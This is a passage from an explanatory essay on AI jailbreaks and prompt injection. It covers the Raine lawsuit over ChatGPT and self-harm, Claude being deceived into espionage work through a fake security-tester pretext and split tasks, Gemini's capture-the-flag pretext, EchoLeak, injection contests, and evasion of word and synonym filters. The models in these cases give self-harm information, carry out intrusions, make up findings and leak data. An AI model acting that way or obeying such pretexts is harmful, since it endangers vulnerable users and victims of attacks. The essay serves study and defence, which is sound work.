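Testing may have missed the effect of long conversations. The parents' lawyers infer from OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o mainly with single prompts. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in those tests, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. The parents don't accept this as the main explanation. They say ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, and they blame a change in OpenAI's rules on self-harm.

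### What OpenAI disputes and what it changed

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company's lawyers argued that ChatGPT had pointed Raine to support more than 100 times, and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings. According to TechSpot, they attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product, and said he had broken terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing's statement that Raine had told the chatbot he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

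The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to PC Gamer.

The two accounts partly agree. ChatGPT may have suggested fiction first, and Raine may then have used it to hide his purpose. ChatGPT may also have directed him to help a hundred times and still given him information it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the parents quoted selected chats that need more context, but it doesn't address who first mentioned writing. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The full transcripts should show who suggested what.

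The user's history of risk factors may matter a great deal to whether ChatGPT caused the death, but it doesn't make it more reasonable for the chatbot to have accepted the character story. If anything, a chatbot has more reason to doubt such a story when the user has described years of suicidal thoughts.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI promised changes, including stronger safeguards for long conversations and easier access to emergency services (Fortune, 2025). It introduced parental controls in September 2025, which the parents call superficial because a parent has to find them and switch them on. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health and a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

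In September 2025, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not by default give instructions for suicide. With teenagers, it would not discuss suicide or self-harm, even for creative writing. It should therefore no longer make a difference if a teenager claims to be writing fiction, provided the company can identify teenage users.

Raine is now part of a larger coordinated proceeding (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability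 cases*, 2026). Four more private suits were filed on 14 October, and the group behind them expects them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day.

### Claude and the supposed security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Willison had heard of no jailbreak that had helped with a real crime when he wrote in March 2024, but the one used in this operation did.

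The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play and says it was key to getting Claude to take part. It seems quite unlike DAN or the grandmother prompts, though, because the users were the ones playing a part. Claude could stay in its usual character, since a helpful assistant would do the same work for a real tester. A defence that keeps the model close to that character, such as Lu and colleagues' activation capping, would therefore have had little to correct.

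The operators also used software to break each attack into small technical tasks and give them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the software kept track of how they fitted together. A reader could similarly ask the publisher's chatbot about the cook's alibi in one conversation, the butler's in the next, and so on through the household. No single answer would reveal the murderer, but the reader could work it out by elimination.

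For the rest of the operation, the group mostly used openly available security-testing tools. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

It is hard to say how much the false identity contributed, because Anthropic published no transcripts and no comparison with the same tasks given to Claude without the cover story. If most of the tasks looked routine, Claude might have done many of them for anyone. The claim to be testers probably mattered most at the start and for tasks that looked suspicious even in isolation. Splitting up the work reduced the number of such tasks.

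Some later tasks fit the story badly. Claude sorted data from the victims' systems by intelligence value, which a company testing its own defences would have little reason to request. An instance that saw only this step might not have known where the data came from. But Anthropic says Claude kept track of the operation across sessions lasting several days, so some instances may have had enough context to notice the mismatch.

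The group's sustained activity triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Detection based on patterns of use can work even when every message seems honest.

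### Attackers posing as contest players

Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a simpler pretext in its *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini for help finding weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised, and Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants break into purpose-built systems to find hidden tokens, and Gemini gave information that could help with a real attack. The attacker used the same excuse in later requests. The same report describes an Iranian group that posed as students working on a university project.

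As with Raine's claim about a character, the model resisted before the attacker gave the pretext and helped afterwards. This is better evidence that the pretext mattered than we have from the espionage campaign, because Anthropic published no such before-and-after comparison for the supposed security testers. But Google described only one conversation, with no repeats, and the attacker changed the wording along with the stated purpose. The model could have helped because of the new wording, or because the second attempt was lucky.

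The excuse of taking part in a security contest is also convincing because it is often true. Contest organisers imitate real weaknesses, so an honest player and an intruder may need to ask the same question.

### Why the text cannot settle the purpose

Suppose a novelist and a liar send a chatbot the same message, word for word. A check that reads only the message has to treat them alike. In terms of probability, reading the message changes the odds that it is a pretext as follows:

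odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of pretexts with such text ÷ share of honest requests with such text)

If liars write just as honest people do, the ratio in brackets is 1, and reading the message doesn't change the odds that the writer is lying. Most liars are presumably less careful than that, so the text can provide some evidence. But if pretexts are rare, most of the messages a check flags may still be honest.

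Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests for help with fiction are pretexts, and that a check catches 95% of the pretexts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretexts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are right. The formula gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 999, and a flag multiplies them by 95 (95% ÷ 1%), which brings them to about 1 to 10.5. For at least half of the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,050 honest requests.

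These numbers are invented, and the true share of pretexts could be much higher for some kinds of request. If one request in ten were a pretext, which is conceivable for a question about some narrow technical detail, the same check would be right about 91% of the requests it flagged. A check that works badly across all fiction could therefore work well on a small, suspicious part of it.

A second check could also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would flag about 902 of the 950 pretexts again but only about 100 of the 9,990 honest requests, so about nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right. But two classifiers that read the same story are unlikely to be independent, because whatever misleads one may also mislead the other. Evidence from outside the story is more useful, such as the request rate that helped expose the espionage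 campaign.

A user's earlier messages can also change how likely it is that a stated purpose is true. Raine had talked for months about his own suicidal thoughts, which made his claim about a character far less believable than the same claim from an unknown novelist. His parents' lawyers allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had programmed GPT-4o to ignore such accumulated evidence of a user's purpose and assume innocent intent with each new interaction.

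### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, parts of which the parents' lawyers reproduce, a model that shouldn't provide something also shouldn't provide it backwards, in code or in another language. This rule doesn't depend on the user's purpose. There is an exception for transforming text that the user supplies, for example by translating it. The model may do this with some material that it shouldn't produce from scratch, including dangerous information, but never with sexual content involving minors.

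The exception makes the folktale experiments of Bisconti and colleagues harder to interpret. Some of the answers they counted as unsafe may only have restated material from the story, and OpenAI's February 2025 rules might have permitted some of those answers as transformations.

The Raines' main complaint about the rules concerns self-harm. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse such content. In May 2024 the Model Spec instead required it to give users space to feel heard and barred it from changing or quitting the conversation. The February 2025 version moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, but still prohibited the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI instructed the model to assume the best intentions and forbade it to ask users to clarify their intent. That last allegation is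 slightly at odds with the world-building offer, which was close to a request for clarification.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec, including limits that apply even when a request is framed as fictional, hypothetical, historical or educational.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. It says Claude is at fault if it refuses to engage with obvious fiction and thought experiments. But it also warns that people may use creative work as cover for harmful requests, and asks Claude to weigh that risk against the value of the work. Since Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves, the constitution suggests imagining the same message from a thousand different users and choosing the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in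 a million would misuse the answer, while others could do so little harm that Claude can grant them even if most senders have bad intentions.

This way of thinking uses the base rate without trying to identify the liar. Let p be the share of pretexts, B the benefit of an answer to an honest user and H the harm when a dishonest one gets it. Answering does more good than harm on average if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

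If one request in a thousand is a pretext, H must be less than 999 times B. Advice on making a fictional burglar sympathetic easily passes this test, but a working recipe for a weapon that could kill thousands fails it, no matter how many of the people asking are novelists. The inequality leaves out how easily a dishonest user could get the same help elsewhere, and nobody can measure B and H precisely, but it shows why a request isn't safe to grant just because pretexts are rare.

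The constitution also says that someone who gets help by giving false context shares responsibility for the harm. This is reasonable for the spies who posed as testers, but much less helpful for suicide, where the person giving the false context is also the person at risk. Whatever its merits in court, OpenAI's argument about misuse has the same weakness when used to guide chatbot design.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

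OpenAI researchers proposed another approach in August 2025, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues. Earlier safety training had taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The researchers argued that this works for openly malicious requests but is brittle when the intent is unclear. They instead trained models to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. In simplified form, each answer earns

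reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a reader tells the publisher's chatbot that he is writing a parody and needs to know the murderer. Naming the murderer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains how the author plants false clues, without revealing the ending, might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would favour the third answer, and it would do so whether or not the parody exists.

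OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues reported that it made answers safer, particularly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and made the remaining failures less severe. They also found the models more helpful. Part of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5 with the older o3, which differs from it in many other ways, but the researchers also ran controlled experiments in which they varied the safety training. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

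Judging the answer has a clear advantage with a pretext like Raine's because the model doesn't have to decide whether the character is real. Practical information about a method is equally dangerous whether it is addressed to the user or attributed to a character. The model should still consider the conversation, because a person at risk needs support as well as an answer that leaves out the dangerous part.

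The approach depends on recognising a harmful answer, which is harder when the answer is a story. If innocent-sounding framing can mislead the judge used in training, as it can the chat models Gao tested, the model being trained could learn to put harmful content inside a narrative.

It also offers little protection against an attack split into separate tasks. The tasks in the espionage campaign looked legitimate individually, and many of the results presumably did too, so a rule applied to each answer separately could allow every step. The developer would also need to look across sessions and accounts, as Anthropic did when it investigated the campaign.

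### Writers and over-refusal

A developer could make its chatbot refuse whole subjects, but that would mostly hurt honest people. The 2022 guidelines that the Raines' lawyers cite covered content that promotes, encourages or "depicts" acts of self-harm. Taken literally, they would rule out help with a scene from *Anna Karenina* or *Romeo and Juliet*. The parents criticise OpenAI for not restoring the old refusal rule. A narrower rule could withhold practical details of self-harm methods from everyone and still let the chatbot discuss a suicidal character, or listen to someone in distress and direct them to human help.

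Writers have good reason to object to broad refusals. Serious fiction deals with murder, abuse and despair, often from the point of view of the person doing the harm. In the worked example above, refusing every flagged request would turn away more than ten honest writers for each pretext it stopped. A beginner with no published work could hardly prove that the novel was real. Some people also write about self-harm to make sense of something that happened to them, and a refusal could make them feel that the subject is shameful. Altman acknowledged a similar drawback in October 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The parents' lawyers dispute that ChatGPT had ever become restrictive.

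Safety is a reason to judge a text by what it would enable, even when no one doubts the writer. A scene has to convince its readers, who will not normally test whether the method in it works. The World Health Organization's 2019 guide to portraying suicide on stage and screen advises against showing the act or the method at all. Help with the character's motives and the family's grief gives a writer most of what the scene needs, without giving someone who is using the story as cover the information they wanted.

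Some writers will object that accuracy is part of their craft and that much of the missing detail is in any library. The objection is fair when the chatbot would only repeat common information. It is much weaker when the chatbot would adapt the information to a user's own circumstances, as the parents allege ChatGPT did for their son, because a library book can't do that.

Security testing is harder to accommodate than fiction. A burglary in a novel only has to look plausible, but a tester needs a tool that works, and so does a spy, so removing the dangerous part of the answer would make it useless to both. But a professional tester has a client who owns the system and can confirm that they gave permission. The model's developer can ask for that kind of evidence before giving an account access to riskier help, while someone starting a first novel has nothing comparable to provide.

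## Prompt injection: instructions written as ordinary prose

The spies who posed as security testers lied to Claude directly, but in indirect prompt injection the user is honest and the attack comes from something the assistant reads. The planted text can work even if it is an ordinary sentence that doesn't look like code or an attack, because a language model has no separate channel for instructions.

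### One stream of text

In the earlier example, a review of a detective novel contains a planted instruction for chatbots to give away the ending. When a reader asks the publisher's chatbot about the reviews, the software around the model creates an input with the publisher's rules followed by the question. The model requests a search for reviews, and the software runs it and adds the results to the input. The model then receives the rules, the question and the reviews as one sequence of tokens.

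Markers in the sequence label each part with a role, such as system, user or tool (the usual label for whatever a search or another program returns). But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the way the model predicts the next token stops a review from affecting its output. If reviews couldn't affect the output, the chatbot couldn't summarise them. Whether the model summarises the planted line, ignores it or obeys it depends only on what it learned in training.

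In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why the attack's name can mislead. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never executes the text. A language model offers no such separation, so David C thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection in the same way. The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider.

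The software also cannot delete every instruction from incoming documents. Emails often contain requests, and an employee who asks an assistant what needs doing today wants to hear about them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of that information by sending the employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what happened. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, the email's text could make Copilot include some of that material in its answer in a form that reached an outside server.

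Anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee was at risk, including confidential messages and project files. The attacker needed no account at the company. The flaw is usually described as "zero-click". The employee did not have to click anything in the email, but did have to use Copilot.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections in incoming text. According to Reddy and Gujral, it would have flagged a blunt command addressed to Copilot, but Aim's email read like a business request to its human recipient. The classifier was probably trained mainly on more typical injections, which address an AI and tell it to disregard its rules. A request to a colleague has neither feature, but Copilot works on that colleague's behalf and could treat the request as an instruction to itself. A stricter classifier would also have had trouble distinguishing the email from the honest requests for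 files that employees send one another all day.

Other safeguards meant to keep data from leaving in an answer also had gaps. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and embedded images from outside content, and report an option to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. These changes make it harder for data to get out and for hostile text to get in, but they don't give the model a reliable way to tell a request from an order.

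Public vulnerability records don't suit this kind of flaw well. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, lists it under command injection, a category from ordinary software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity scores on the same ten-point scale, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data would have left from OpenAI's systems, so a company watching its own network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no sign of a campaign against real users.

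EchoLeak is better evidence that a widely used business product was vulnerable than that criminals were exploiting it, because the only known attack was a demonstration by researchers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but Greshake and colleagues had already manipulated Bing Chat through a web page in 2023.

### Role markers and writing style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured whether models keep track of where text came from. They put each passage of ordinary web text between the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its answer. They then trained a probe to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

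For any token t, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness":

Userness(t) = P(user | h)

Here h is the model's internal activity at that token. If the probe assigns 80% to user, 12% to tool and 8% to the rest, the token's Userness is 80%, regardless of its marker.

The first test used a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% when Ye and colleagues removed all the markers, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The probe's result therefore depended almost entirely on how the passage was written.

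They then took 200 real conversations and labelled the users' messages as tool output, as if they had come from a web page. In four open models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never passed 20%. Style therefore had much more influence than the marker when the two conflicted. This means a planted request that sounds like a user can look to the model much like a request from the actual user.

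Userness seems to affect behaviour. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages. They hid the same command in the pages, telling the agent to send out a private file, and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

Wang and colleagues warn that probes often learn familiar phrasing, but that is less of a concern here because the training text was identical across roles. The probe might still be measuring something broader than the source of the text, such as whether the text calls for a reply. The surrounding text might also have raised Userness and made the command more persuasive for separate reasons. That second explanation is less likely because Ye and colleagues found that Userness still predicted success when they controlled for the role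 that the surrounding text claimed. A stronger test would change the internal activity directly without changing the words, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

The probes also suggest why long system prompts work poorly. The later a passage came in the input, the less the model's internal activity resembled its activity on system text, and adding more system markers did not help. If the publisher puts its rule about spoilers after ten pages on tone and opening hours, the model may give the rule less authority than if it came first.

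### What the contests found

Public contests show how people exploit these weaknesses when they have time and an incentive. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or provide information on a topic. Entrants won if their email made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. They knew how the defences worked and learned which steps each email had completed, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies.

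The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, with 839 participants and 461,640 attempts. Of about 371,000 emails in the first phase, 362,000 reached the model, and 180,000 of these escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails made the assistant use its email tool, and 3,000 did so with the right address and content. About 19% of the emails that the detectors caught triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Wording that gets past a detector apparently often has less effect on the model.

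The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and no email beat GPT-4o mini when all of them were running. They changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered most.

The security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a broader contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 scenarios in which 22 models acted as agents, for example as shopping assistants. Entrants could message the agent directly or plant text in the material it read. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct messages in 5.7%. The mix of tasks differed between the two methods, but the gap was wider for forbidden actions alone (36.8% against 4.2%). Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

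*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a late 2025 contest focused on indirect injection, which tested 13 models in 41 scenarios covering office tools, programming and operating a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

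| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Successes ÷ attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | 370,724 | about 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the contests by difficulty. LLMail entrants had to get past detectors without seeing the replies. In the late 2025 contest, the organisers asked for such extra safeguards to be turned off, and they showed entrants the conversation and the exact action to trigger. The spring contest's 3.4% is also much lower than its 27.1% for planted text, partly because one session could contain many attempts.

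In late 2025, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look safer than it is.

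According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, then opened a three-week bug bounty against agents as customers use them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn, under 1% of the attacks carried over from the contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

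Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then showed that new attacks still worked. They had groups of AI agents search for injections in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries per scenario. The agents always tried to trigger a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. When the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, was used, Argon itself resisted every attack in 66 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one each. With a limit of 150 tries, weaker Gemini attackers almost never succeeded against Argon, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios. An unchanged model can therefore become less resistant over time as attackers get better models.

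A harmless action gives the model no sign of danger, so the test measures whether the model separates instructions from data, not whether it can spot a theft. Models may be better at resisting injected instructions to do something harmful. Google's safeguards outside the model were also turned off during the test. In a smaller test on a production version of Gemini 3.6 Flash with safeguards on, a more modest attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

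*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark built on 40 agent tasks, gives a rougher average across many models. A judge model counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while programmed checks counted 15.4%.

### Stories or office prose?

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attempts in their contest by strategy, with 27 strategies in all and about four per attempt. Each share below is their count for a strategy divided by the total number of attempts.

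| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a plausible reason for the action | 51% | 3.5% |
| Posing as an authority or as the user | 41% | 3.4% |
| Hiding the request in ordinary-looking content | 38% | 3.4% |
| Claiming urgency | 24% | 3.3% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Emotional appeals | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Entrants gave a plausible reason about fifteen times as often as they used a fictional frame, but the two strategies had almost the same success rate. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Most attempts combined several strategies, so it is hard to tell from these rates which one made an attempt succeed.

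Fiction produced the most widely reusable attack. A group of 63 nearly identical entries presenting the situation as a simulation succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The next most versatile group covered eight scenarios. One person submitted all 63 entries, so the result may depend heavily on that entrant's skill and persistence. But almost any action can also be presented as part of a simulation, whereas a business reason for changing a hotel booking wouldn't help with editing a program.

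In LLMail-Inject, the top teams often imitated the markers that separate speakers' turns. Many other entries read like normal work email. One successful entry was a chatty note in which a supposed colleague with an angry boss offered pizza and beer in return for a favour. In the spring 2025 contest, imitations of official system instructions were among the most common methods.

Stories are probably less useful in prompt injection than in jailbreaks because the requested action is often ordinary. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain something dangerous needs an excuse, and fiction provides one. An email assistant routinely sends messages, so the attacker mainly has to make one more message look like part of the job. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that their strongest attacker was better than the others at making the unwanted action seem necessary for the user's task.

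### Training models to rank instructions

One defence is to train the model to give different sources different authority. System rules come first and the user's requests second. The model may use text from tools as information but should never follow instructions it contains. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". Meta's SecAlign model uses a related method, in which training favours responses to the user's request over responses to injected instructions.

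Such training helps, but older tests exaggerated how much. Meta SecAlign had followed under 5% of the injections in earlier benchmarks, most of which reused a few fixed templates. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest, it followed 32%. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, followed 22.8%, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks. GPT-5 mini followed 47% and GPT-4o 58%. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of ranking.

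Ye and colleagues would attribute the drop to memorisation. A model can resist an injection because it recognises that the text came from a web page, or because it has seen similar attacks. Only the first ability should help with an email that resembles no known attack. The contest emails may also have been better attacks, which would lower the score of a model that tracked sources imperfectly. Under either explanation, the older scores are a poor guide to how a model will handle a determined attacker.

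Training a model to be suspicious can make it less useful. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that learns to distrust requests to upload files will also distrust them when they come from its user. They don't measure this effect, but LLMail-Inject reports some drawbacks of other defences. The organisers set their detectors to flag fewer than 5% of honest texts, which could still mean up to one false alarm in every 20 emails. They also tried marking all the email text with unusual characters so that the model could recognise it as data. With long inputs, this stopped nearly every attack on Phi-3, but perhaps only because Phi-3 could no longer read the emails properly. GPT-4o mini remained usable with the same marking, but attacks still got through.

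### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The other approach is to accept that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text and to limit what can happen when it does. A well-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. CaMeL plans its steps from the user's request, and retrieved text can supply information for those steps but can't add new ones. If an employee asks for a summary of an email, the plan contains no step for sending anything, so an instruction in the email to send a file can't make the system send one. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

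David C recommends this general approach and cites a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, Copilot couldn't have searched internal files while processing an outsider's email, so EchoLeak would have failed even if Copilot had followed all of the email's instructions.

The publisher could apply the same rule by giving one chatbot the manuscript and using another, without it, to read reviews. Suppose strangers plant 1,000 instructions to reveal the ending in those reviews, and each works 0.5% of the time. The review chatbot would follow about five of them, but it couldn't reveal the ending because it doesn't have the manuscript. A single chatbot with both the manuscript and the reviews would spoil the book for about five readers.

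The drawback for the publisher is that neither chatbot can tell a reader whether a critic's complaint about chapter nine is fair, because that takes both the review and the manuscript. Under the strict rule, Copilot couldn't compare a customer's email with the company's contract, which is the sort of job people buy it for. A system that fixes its plan in advance also handles requests such as "do whatever the client asks in this email" badly, because the user wants the email to determine the next step.

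Restricting actions doesn't make the content true, either. A planted review could still lead the second chatbot to report that critics hated the book. If a plan already includes sending a message, hostile text might still influence its contents, unless the design also controls which information may go to which recipient.

Neither Dziemian and colleagues nor Kurakin and colleagues think better training will be enough on its own, and both call for protection outside the model. David C goes further and advises organisations to treat injection as a risk that will remain, to log what their systems do, and to look for failed actions that may show an attacker refining an attempt. David C also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection had an established remedy, but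 attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into websites everywhere without using the remedy.

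## Defences that match words and patterns

Operators can't withhold secrets that a chatbot needs for its job, such as the manuscript in the publisher's case, so they also try to block bad requests before the model answers. The simplest way is to look for particular words, formats or known attack texts. These surface-pattern defences and the ways around them are older than chatbots.

### Spam filters and good words

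A statistical spam filter learns from labelled mail how strongly each word suggests spam. The common "naive Bayes" filter adds up one number per word:

score = starting value + sum of log(word's frequency in spam ÷ its frequency in honest mail)

The filter blocks any message whose score passes a threshold. Early spammers misspelled the words that raised the score. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied another trick, in which the spammer leaves the advertisement unchanged and adds words that lower the score.

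Suppose the publisher's filter adds 3 points for "murderer" and 2 for "ending", subtracts 1 each for "scenery" and "author", and blocks any message that scores 4 or more. A question containing "murderer" and "ending" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the reader adds a compliment containing "scenery" and "author", the same question gets through because the message now scores 3.

Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Adding random dictionary words made spam look even more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages that way. Words common in news or newsgroups but rare in spam worked much better. With the best lists, adding about 112 words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 did the same for a "maximum entropy" filter, which sets all the word weights together.

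An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 29 words to get past the first filter and 9 to get past the second, though finding them took more than 60,000 tests per filter. In normal use, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other. Its accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to how it would do against someone probing it.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Padding had reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on padded messages, the filters blocked about as much as they had before the padding. But the test used padding from the same word lists, and a real spammer would look for new ones. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can learn faster than spammers.

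### Verdicts that flip with a synonym

Neural classifiers use context as well as individual words, so they might cope better with a change of vocabulary. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tested one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted whether one sentence follows from another. Their program made 60 altered copies of a text, then recombined the copies that changed the model's output most, for up to 20 rounds. It had access only to the model's verdicts and confidence scores.

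The program reversed the verdict on 97% of the reviews by changing an average of 14.7% of the words, and on 70% of the sentence pairs by changing an average of 23%. In one negative review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters" and made a few similar swaps, and the model called the review positive. Human volunteers still gave the original verdict in 92.3% of their answers about altered reviews.

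Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked BERT, a stronger model trained on a large body of general text. Their program, TextFooler, deleted each word in turn to find which ones most affected BERT's classification, then replaced those with synonyms. When it changed 6.1% of the words in long film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%.

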